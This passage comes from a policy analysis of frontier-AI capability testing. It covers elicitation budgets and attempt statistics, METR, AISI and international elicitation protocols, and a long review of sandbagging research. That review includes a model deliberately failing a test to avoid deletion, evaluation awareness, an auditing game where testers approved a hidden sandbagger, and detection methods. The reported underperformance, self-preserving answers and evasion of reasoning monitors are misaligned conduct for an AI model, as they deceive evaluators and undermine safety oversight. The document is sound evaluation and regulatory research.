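The published curves for hacking show no natural maximum dose, so a regulator would have to choose one. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is the least an attacker could expect to spend per success. A hostile government might pay ten times as much to break into a power company, so this point is not an upper limit on attackers' budgets. Prices per token also keep falling, so a budget that only a government can afford today may be within a criminal's reach in a year or two.

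### What 100 failures can rule out

If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate per attempt is below about 3 percent. But if the rate is 3 percent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^100).

The two 95 percent figures match because the testers' upper bound is the success rate at which 100 attempts would all fail only 5 percent of the time. At that rate, at least one of the 100 would succeed the other 95 percent of the time. However many attempts the testers make, even if all of them fail, they can't rule out that an attacker who tries equally often will probably succeed.

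Testers therefore need to make many more attempts than the attacker would. If an attacker will make *m* attempts and the regulator wants the chance of any success to be at most *q*, the number of straight failures needed is

*n* = *m* × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

If an attacker tries 100 times and the tolerated risk is 5 percent, *n* is 5,841. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, that would cost about $58,000 for one task, which any large developer could afford. For a set of 71 tasks, it would cost about $4 million.

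The upper bound is a worst case, and the true success rate may well be zero. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If a bug cuts off the instructions every time, 100 failures provide no more evidence about the model than one does.

The bound also applies only to the setup the testers used. AISI's models solved some hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. On one of those tasks, a hundred failures at 10 million tokens would show that the success rate at that budget is low, but an attacker with 50 million tokens might succeed within a few tries. More attempts protect testers against bad luck, but they don't make up for a weak prompt, a small budget or a model that fails on purpose.

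### Written procedures for elicitation

Several organizations have tried to turn elicitation from a craft into a procedure. The most detailed method is in METR's 2024 guidelines. Testers divide their tasks into a development set, on which they can practice as much as they like, and a test set for the final score. They then sort every failure by its cause:

| Type of failure | Example | What to do in the final test |
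|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development set, then let remaining failures stand |
| Tradeoff: a fix helps here but may hurt elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and let later failures stand |

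Testers practice until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every major cause of the other failures or the five most important causes. A third party can then read the records of the final test to check that none of the remaining failures are spurious.

The guidelines also list warning signs. If a model fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If the score drops after researchers exclude or repeat some runs, they may be gaming the result. The testers should run the whole procedure on a familiar model as a positive control.

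Finally, the testers sign a statement that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

Counting spurious failures as successes would be a good rule to put into law, because it would give developers a reason to look for bugs in their own tests. But someone has to decide which failures are spurious, and a developer could label a spurious failure as real to avoid counting it as a success. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

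AISI's July 2025 protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. They have to choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They must keep the data used for tuning separate from the data used for the final score. They report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also check whether they have fixed glaring failures, whether the model is using its tools properly, and whether any prompting methods are left to try.

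The protocol uses elicitation partly to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A model's score with simple prompts may suggest what an amateur could get from it, while its score in an elaborate scaffold with many cooperating copies may be closer to what a government could get. Testing at several levels of effort is a sensible replacement for a single maximum dose, because each level then corresponds to a threat that officials can discuss.

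The newest of the three documents is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026. The network brings together nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the European Union. Its advice is for outside evaluators, and it suggests dividing the test questions three ways:

- Testers use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves.
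- They tune their prompts and settings on about 70 to 80 percent of the questions.
- They keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen until the final test.

This division guards against the opposite mistake, tuning the setup so closely to particular questions that the model looks more capable than it is. But it leaves few tasks for the final score when a test is small. With 71 tasks, only 14 to 21 would be left, so each would be worth 5 to 7 percentage points.

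The document tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. It warns that the same model may perform differently depending on which company serves it, for example because one company compresses the weights to save money. It also says evaluators should run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and read the records of failed runs.

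The network also addresses a problem that any legal standard would face. A fair comparison between models seems to call for identical prompts, but a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. The document recommends keeping the scoring identical and letting the prompts vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Its main limitation is that it does not cover tests of agents, which use tools over many steps. It says that many of its practices apply to them too, but refers readers elsewhere for scaffolds and related problems. Simulated cyberattacks are tests of agents, so international guidance is most limited for the kind of test where the elicitation gap seems to be largest.

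### What published studies disclose

Academic researchers rarely report enough about elicitation for a reader to judge it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a scholarly database for records from 2022 to early 2026 that mentioned language models. Among the 112,303 results, they identified 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a task in an applied field such as medicine, law, coding, education or science. They used an AI model to extract the details and checked a sample of its work against that of human readers.

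For 4,766 of these papers, they could also analyze the full text:

| What the full text discloses | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| The date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.18% |

The last figure is 36 papers out of 3,052. The share rose from 0.6 percent of papers published in 2023 to 3 percent of those from 2026, so reporting is improving slowly.

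The papers also tended to test old models. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model of the time, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. This estimate depends heavily on guessed dates. Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

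The audit is a warning to lawmakers who plan to rely on published research. If a paper says a model could not do something, the reader usually can't tell whether the researchers had turned on its reasoning mode or given it any tools. The audit doesn't show that better elicitation would have changed any particular result, and few of the papers tested for dangerous abilities. AI companies and government institutes may well report more of these details.

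### What the evidence does to each view

The evidence weighs against a drug-style standard that relies on one score at one fixed budget, but it is compatible with a standard that describes how to run a good test. Such a standard could require results at several budgets, enough attempts to match a stated attacker, and a check of every failed run for spurious causes. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer lets the model solve new tasks. The dose analogy works fairly well where testers can find that point, as on HealthBench. Otherwise, the budget has to be a policy decision about which attackers to guard against, and that decision will need regular updates.

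Critics of the analogy are right that a capability score describes the model and the setup together, but the scores are not arbitrary. They rise with the budget in a fairly regular way, at least on AISI's hacking tasks, and METR's results barely changed when it swapped its own scaffolds for commercial ones. A careful evaluation can give a useful lower limit on what a model can do.

For those who would regulate the developer's argument, these findings confirm that the assumption of adequate elicitation needs its own evidence. Current practice often falls short. METR based its conclusion that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was low risk partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise that its elicitation effort "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The reviewers gave this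 part of the framework 75 percent, but wanted to know what resources the developer thought those actors had.

Systematic retesting would do the most to settle the dispute. METR suggested in 2024 that a second team should try to beat the first team's result, and a regulator could do this for a large sample of models that had passed their tests. The second team would get perhaps ten times the budget and a free choice of prompts, tools and training. If it got many of these models to succeed at tasks they had failed, a pass would mean little. If 59 independent retests overturned no passes, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that this much extra effort would overturn fewer than 5 percent of them.

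## Whether models underperform on purpose and whether testers can tell

A second team with a larger budget can discover that the first team used a weak prompt or stopped too early, but it can't expose a model that holds back from both teams. If models sandbag and testers can't tell, a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it is safe, however carefully the testers ran the test.

Researchers have plenty of evidence that models can sandbag when people tell or train them to, but the evidence that models do it on their own comes from a few staged tests.

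### Sandbagging on request and by training

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. The models' scores fell on those tests but mostly held steady on harmless ones. The researchers also trained other models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) cites this work as showing that leading models can underperform selectively when instructed to.

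These results matter mainly because a developer could be dishonest. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests, and an AI company could train a model to underperform on the government's tests. An honest developer could also cause sandbagging by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer may try to remove a dangerous skill through further training but only hide it.

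### Underperformance that nobody requested

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported some of the best-known cases of models underperforming on purpose in 2024. Its testers gave models an arithmetic test, along with documents saying that a high score would lead the developers to remove the models' arithmetic skills. Some models did badly, though nobody had told them to.

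O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar test that Apollo and OpenAI ran together in 2025. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

In both tests, the testers gave the models a reason to underperform. It is much less clear that models sandbag in ordinary evaluations, where nobody plants a threat. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 leading systems. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted but had no evidence yet of models trying it spontaneously. This is mildly reassuring, but those models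 are now at least a year old, and skillful sandbagging might leave no evidence.

A newer experiment suggests that a model's beliefs about a test strongly affect its performance. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, they added a note to each question, telling Kimi that the question was a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat high performance as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43 percent of the questions with the note and on none without it.

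In about half of its attempts with the note, Kimi's written reasoning included doubts that the note was true. Kimi sandbagged in about 6 percent of those attempts, compared with about 95 percent of the attempts in which it accepted the note. But the researchers had prompted Kimi to play a model that conceals a goal, so its behavior in the experiment is closer to sandbagging on request than to spontaneous sandbagging.

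Haroen and colleagues first looked for models that would conceal their goals without such a prompt. They placed 13 open-weight models in situations that threatened them with consequences such as decommissioning. None reliably faked good behavior because it thought someone was watching. The tests examined conduct rather than hidden skills, and they didn't include the leading closed models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. Overall, the evidence suggests that current models can sandbag when they have a reason to, but researchers have only seen them do it when the researchers supplied the reason.

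### Evaluation awareness as a failure of blinding

Drug trial researchers sometimes check blinding by asking patients to guess which treatment they received. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed. AI testers can similarly check whether a model can tell a test from real use.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of a model working as a research assistant in a simulated AI lab. The testers mainly want to know whether the model will sabotage safety research. They also study whether it can distinguish tests from real use and whether it tends to do so.

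A model can recognize a test far more often than it says so. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. O'Brien reports that the model could tell it was being tested 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for the previous version. But it said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Testers who relied on the model to mention its suspicions would have concluded that their blinding was working well.

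In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. A Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 percent of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

The figures for the two models measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 80 to 96 percent. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests, while Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. If Mythos 5.2 considers that possibility just as often in ordinary use, doing so doesn't help it distinguish tests from real conversations. A better measure of blinding would compare how often the model considers it in each setting.

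Blinding is also harder to restore in AI testing than in a drug trial, where a placebo can look exactly like the real pill. Testers can make a simulated office more realistic, but a request to break into a practice network will probably always look like a test.

### Why awareness does not prove sandbagging

A model that recognizes it is being tested may do its best, behave as it otherwise would, or hold back. To show that it is sandbagging, testers need evidence that it did worse than it could have and that it did so deliberately.

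Anthropic has tried to measure how far a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. For its system card on Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator examined the model's internal activity in transcripts of behavioral tests. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, which meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

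In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behavior. The criticism is fair, because the 43 percent could include cases in which the model behaved better than usual and cases in which the effect was trivial. The transcripts also came from tests of conduct, so they provide little evidence about whether the model hides its skills.

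A model's stated plan to sandbag may not affect its score. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately made models more aware of being tested. Sandbagging increased overall, but on programming tasks the models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then produced correct code. The paper suggests that having to write code that runs made it harder for them to follow through.

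### The auditing game

To find out whether testers can detect sandbagging, AISI had one team of researchers hide it and another look for it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, for a blue team of about the same size. The blue team didn't know how many of the models sandbagged or how the red team had trained them.

The sandbaggers were password-locked: the red team had trained them to underperform unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The trigger let the researchers check that the skill was still there. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one test, by a statistically significant margin. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to see whether the blue team would raise false alarms.

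The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe and hacking exercises. The blue team had 160 working hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could also train them. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90 percent to each of the two sandbaggers and at most 50 percent to each of the three honest models.

In the first phase, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. It was also 95 percent confident that an honest model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the small model that the blue team was using as its trusted reference, with extra layers that made it look bigger but did nothing. The team expected more from a larger model and took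 its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. (The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the stated percentages may be exaggerated.)

Once it was allowed to train the models, the blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent and stopped suspecting one honest model. But it lowered its estimate for Oak, the other sandbagger, from 93 to 49 percent. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could train any model on them. The team finished with two correct judgments out of five.

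AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, counts ten methods in all. The researchers tried some of them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so those results may be too optimistic.

| Method | When tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts of the tests | During the game | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; raised false alarms about honest models |
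| Changing the prompt to raise scores | During the game | Raised some honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
| Having the model write the user's messages, to see if it gives itself away | Mostly after | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than honest models |
| Deception probes, which look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity | During the game | Correctly pointed to Cedar; failed on Oak and raised false alarms |
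| Sandbagging probes, trained on examples of deliberate underperformance | After | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding random noise to the weights | After | Small gains, in honest models too |
| Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into features that people can label | After | Some suspicious features; the researchers disagreed about their value |
| Training on an example from the same test | During and after | Recovered the hidden performance of both sandbaggers; raised some honest models' scores |
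| Training on an example from a different test | During and after | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | During and after | No gains in the sandbaggers; most scores fell |

The game also confirmed that people can deliberately build models that evade detection. The game was a hard test for the blue team. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the same team caught one of the two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms. But a regulator has to plan for hard cases, because a dishonest developer would want to create one.

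Outside testers often have to rely on the methods that did worst. Anyone who can use a model can change the prompt and read the answers, but using probes requires access to the model's internals, and the best method requires permission to train it.

### Recovering a skill without proving intent

The blue team had the most success by training the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the test, then keeping the version that scored highest. This raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. After the game, the researchers found that the same method raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points.

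But honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Ordinary under-elicitation can explain such gains. Even in Oak's case, most of the gain did not reflect sandbagging, because its password raised its score by only 13 points.

Training can also raise the scores of honest models, so it is hard to tell from a large rise whether a particular model was sandbagging. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models sandbag, and that training raises the scores of all 5 by at least 10 points. If it does the same for 19 of the 95 honest models, 24 models will show a large rise, and only 5 of them, about 21 percent, will be sandbaggers.

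For a regulator who only wants to know what a model can do, the cause of a low score may not matter. If training raises the model's score on a hacking test from 20 to 60 percent, the regulator should use 60 percent, whether the model was holding back or needed an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training in the short term, to remove possible sandbagging before anyone can detect it reliably.

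Detection still matters because deliberate underperformance would be a warning about the model's other behavior. A developer who finds a bad prompt can fix it, but one who finds that a model lies about its hacking skills should also trust the model's safety research less.

Training also has practical limits. Testers need correct examples, which may not exist for a task such as planning a long research project. If they can judge answers but not write them, they could reward good attempts instead, though a model could defeat this by deliberately avoiding good attempts, which is called exploration hacking. Training a reasoning model on another model's examples may also disrupt its normal reasoning, which could lower its score even if it wasn't sandbagging.

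### Whether other methods recover hidden skills

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for recovering hidden skills from test models. Some models were password-locked, and others had also been trained with a method called circuit breaking, which made their skills harder to recover. Good prompts recovered the skills in multiple-choice tests, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's programming skills. The researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have enough access.

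Another method, noise injection, takes fewer resources. Testers add small random changes to a model's weights and repeat the test. If the model was performing at its full ability, the changes will usually lower its score. If it was sandbagging, they may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before they damage the skill, so its score may rise.

Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method on their models. On the tests where a model was sandbagging, its best score with noise averaged about 1.09 times its normal score, compared with 1.04 times on the tests where it wasn't. For a model that normally scores 40 percent, that is a difference of about two percentage points, too small to reveal much about a single model. Noise had worked much better on models following instructions to sandbag, typically doubling their scores.

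A newer method is to look for changes inside the model. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. The researchers asked four models the same 400 multiple-choice questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with instructions that gave them an incentive to answer incorrectly.

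For each pair of heads, the researchers measured how closely their outputs varied together across the questions. They counted the strongest quarter of these relationships as links and sorted the heads into groups that normally worked together. When the models were sandbagging, the heads had fewer links within their groups. This was true for all four models under all four grouping methods. The drops were small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, but rewording the honest instructions never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

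The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In all 16 combinations, this again recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. Training small adjustments to the selected heads worked better. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it raised one sandbagging model's score from about 24 to 71 percent, compared with 68 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

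Niyigaba and colleagues also tested these methods on models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each method recovered. The base models had not been trained to follow instructions before the researchers hid their skills, while the instruct models had.

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
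|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

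No method was best on all four models, and noise injection was nearly useless. The attention-head method was the most consistent, but on the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well or better and doesn't require access to the weights.

The fine-tuning results are more troubling because they conflict with AISI's auditing game, in which training on one example recovered the full performance of password-locked models. Fine-tuning recovered little from these models. The two groups used different models and training procedures, and the results here varied widely from run to run. A law that required "fine-tuning" without describing how to do it might accomplish little. It would be better to require several methods and use the highest score.

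### Scores that are too low to be honest

Testers can also look for sandbagging in a model's answers, using an idea from neuropsychology. Some people exaggerate memory loss, for example to win compensation. To detect this, psychologists can show someone a series of objects, then ask which of two objects was in the series. A person who remembers nothing will get about half the answers right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

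Cacioli tried this on AI models using questions with ten possible answers. A model that guesses on 500 of these questions should get about 50 right. It has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 30 or fewer right, so a score that low would be strong evidence that something other than ignorance was affecting its answers.

Cacioli told three small models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, on 500 questions in each of four subjects. To limit false alarms across the 12 combinations of model and subject, the study used a strict threshold, equivalent to 29 or fewer correct answers out of 500. No combination met it. The lowest score was 78 correct answers, or 15.6 percent, which was better than guessing.

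Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answers as before on most questions. The third, Llama-3-8B, did underperform, but mainly by favoring the options labeled E and F, so it got the question right when one of those was correct.

When Qwen and Phi were given a more specific instruction, to choose the answer they thought least likely to be correct, they scored as low as 2.4 and 3 percent. They could identify correct answers well enough to score below chance, but being told to "underperform" didn't lead them to do so.

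Larger models may behave differently. Niyigaba and colleagues' scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B got only about 6.5 percent of a set of science questions right when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent. The below-chance test would easily have detected the underperformance, unless many of the answers were refusals or impossible to score.

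In a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) examined Llama-3-8B's preference for certain letters by reordering the options so that different answers appeared under each letter. When told to sandbag, the model chose E about half the time whether or not the options were reordered. With the options reordered, it got 72.1 percent of questions right when the correct answer was E and 4.3 percent when it was A. When answering honestly, it scored about 38 percent.

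Testers could easily check for this kind of pattern without access to the model's internals. But only one small model has shown it so far, and nobody knows how often models that aren't sandbagging would show it under pressure. The below-chance test is also limited. A score well below chance is good evidence of sandbagging, but even people who fake memory loss seldom score below chance, so an ordinary score doesn't rule it out.

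Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of a plan to underperform, which helps when the model writes down its plan, as o3 apparently did. However, Cacioli cites work by Li and Siegel in which, 16 to 36 percent of the time, leading models sandbagged without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning.

### Test models as positive controls

Testers can check whether their methods would find a hidden capability by trying them on a model known to have one. For this purpose, such a model is a better positive control than an older, honest model, which can reveal broken tools but not a failure to detect sandbagging. Including one would help give the evaluation what clinical trials call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real effect.

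A regulator could send testers a mixture of password-locked and honest models without saying which is which. Testers would have to recover the locked models' hidden skills before anyone relied on their finding that a new model lacked a dangerous ability. The honest models are essential if testers also claim to detect sandbagging, because without them a team could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

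Showing that a team can reliably catch sandbaggers would take more models than the auditing game used. If a team catches 29 sandbaggers out of 29, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the team would catch more than 90 percent of similar sandbaggers, since 0.9^29 is less than 0.05. AISI's main game had only two sandbaggers, both built from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't support a numerical guarantee.

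Methods that work on password-locked models may not work on a model that sandbags to protect a goal of its own. A password-locked model has learned to underperform much as it might learn any other habit, and one correct example may be enough to break that habit. A model with a goal to protect might instead adapt to the testers' efforts. An elicitation method must therefore at least recover a locked model's skills, but doing so doesn't prove that it would work on a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

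Natural sandbaggers may be easier to detect than locked models. A locked model doesn't need to work out when to underperform, so its written reasoning may contain nothing suspicious. A natural sandbagger might have to work out whether it was being tested, which answers to get wrong and how badly to do, which would give testers more evidence to find. A method that fails on locked models could therefore still catch natural sandbaggers.

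Better test models would have a reason to underperform, not just a trigger. Haroen and colleagues moved toward this by training Kimi on invented documents that made the note about dangerous capabilities more believable. Its rate of sandbagging with the note rose from 43 to 96 percent, while the rate without the note stayed at zero. Testers could look for sandbagging the same way, by training a model to believe that a high score will have bad consequences and checking whether its score falls. A fall would be evidence that the model is willing to sandbag. An unchanged score wouldn't rule that out, because the training might have failed to convince the model.

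### What sandbagging means for each view

A drug-style standard can't depend on blinding if models often detect that they are being tested. It could instead require testers to use methods that still work when the model detects the test, such as training it on examples, and to show first that those methods work on models known to have hidden skills. Testers would have clear steps to follow, but developers would have to let them fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is the best protection against sandbagging that researchers have found so far, and a standard that allowed only prompting would exclude it.

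Critics of the drug analogy see sandbagging as a real difference between models and medicines, and the auditing game supports their doubts that testers can certify a model as honest. Their case is weaker when testers only want to measure what a model can do, because researchers have often recovered hidden skills without first proving that anyone hid them. There is also still little evidence that models sandbag in ordinary evaluations.

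The evidence most supports those who want to regulate the developer's argument. A developer can't assume that its model did its best, and different models may need different evidence that they did. But in the auditing game, a skilled team that could not yet train the models confidently approved a sandbagger, so a regulator should be wary of any argument that rests mainly on transcripts that look normal.

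Testers could answer part of the question by giving a current frontier model the same dangerous tasks many times, randomly choosing each time whether to tell it that a high score would lead to restrictions. If the model normally succeeds half the time, detecting a drop of 5 percentage points would take roughly 1,600 independent attempts in each group. AISI's hacking tests cost $10 per attempt on average, and at that rate the experiment would cost about $32,000.

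A drop would show that the model underperforms when it has a reason to. If there were no drop, the model might not have believed the warning, so testers should also train it on worked examples. They should then check whether its scores rise more than better prompts and larger budgets can explain. Repeating both experiments on many models would show how often a passing result misses a skill the model has. A confirmed case of natural sandbagging would be even more useful, because researchers could test their detection methods on a model that nobody had told or trained to underperform.

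## Whether the model in use is still the model that was tested

Even if testers elicit everything a model can do and the model does not sandbag, their results apply only to the system they tested. Drug law requires a standardized product for this reason. Developers, customers and outsiders can all change an AI system after it is tested.

Some changes after release remove safeguards, so the model helps with requests it used to refuse. Others give it new abilities. Researchers have much more evidence of lost safeguards than of new dangerous abilities. Testers can prepare for lost safeguards by testing the model with its safeguards switched off, but new abilities are harder to prepare for.

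### Who can change a model and who would notice

The first five rows of this table assume a closed model, which people use through the developer's servers.

| Change | Could testers foresee it? | Can anyone observe it? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Often, if the developer shares its plans | The developer can; outsiders may notice only different behavior | Yes |
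| A customer fine-tunes it through the developer's service | In general, but not the exact data | The developer can inspect the data, though customers can disguise harmful examples | Yes, the developer can withdraw the new version |
| A customer builds a new scaffold or adds a tool | Partly, since designs keep improving | The developer sees the requests but not all the software behind them | Partly, by blocking the customer |
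| A user spends a larger computing budget | Yes | The developer can | Yes, with a usage limit |
| Someone weakens or gets around the safeguards | Yes, by testing without them | The developer sometimes can | Usually, with a repair |
| Someone edits open weights | In general, but not every method | Only if that person publishes the result or gets caught | No |

If the weights are open, nobody can reliably observe or reverse any of these changes, because each user runs a private copy.

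New scaffolds and larger budgets can make a model succeed at tasks it had failed, as the experiments on elicitation showed. The developer's updates can do the same, as the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

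### Whether a model's name refers to one system

A rule about changes works only if people can tell that a change has happened. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that outsiders often can't. Security researchers who report a flaw in ordinary software give the exact version, and anyone can check whether they have it. But an AI model's public name refers to a service that the company may alter at any time.

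In their notation, a name *i*, used in a context *c*, leads to a configuration *s*:

*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*

A model's name is stable over a set of contexts if it refers to the same configuration in all of them. A context can be a time, a country, an account or a server. The configuration includes the weights and everything else that might affect the model's behavior, such as the developer's standing instructions, search tools, safety filters, settings, software and hardware.

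Every safety claim therefore has two parts: that a system had a certain property when testers examined it, and that people who use its name later will reach the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if the name refers to the same system wherever and whenever people mean to rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but people can't use the name to find that system again.

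A researcher who can't reproduce a result doesn't know whether the result was wrong or the model has changed. A regulator who certified a model before release can't tell whether the certificate still applies. A customer who uses the model through another company's servers can't tell whether that company has compressed or altered it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it now flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. Later that year, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version the company released to fix the problem.

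They also tested the most detailed identifier they could find. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a code with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. Four of the names include a date, which marks a snapshot, a version that is supposed to stay fixed.

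| Model | Share of answers with the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, general name | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, general name | 7.2% | 223 |

An auditor can't use these codes to confirm that a model is unchanged, but the figures don't show that the weights changed or that any change mattered. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained exactly what the codes mean, and different codes could come from different machines running the same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis define an unstable name as one that leads to "more than one materially different configuration", but they didn't check whether the model behaved differently under different codes.

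The overlaps between names suggest that at least some of the variation is harmless. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which it points to according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November snapshots shared no codes with any other name. So the codes probably distinguish one snapshot from another, even though they vary a great deal within each.

### What version names and cryptographic checks can prove

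There are several ways to check a model's identity, and each leaves something unproved.

| Check | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
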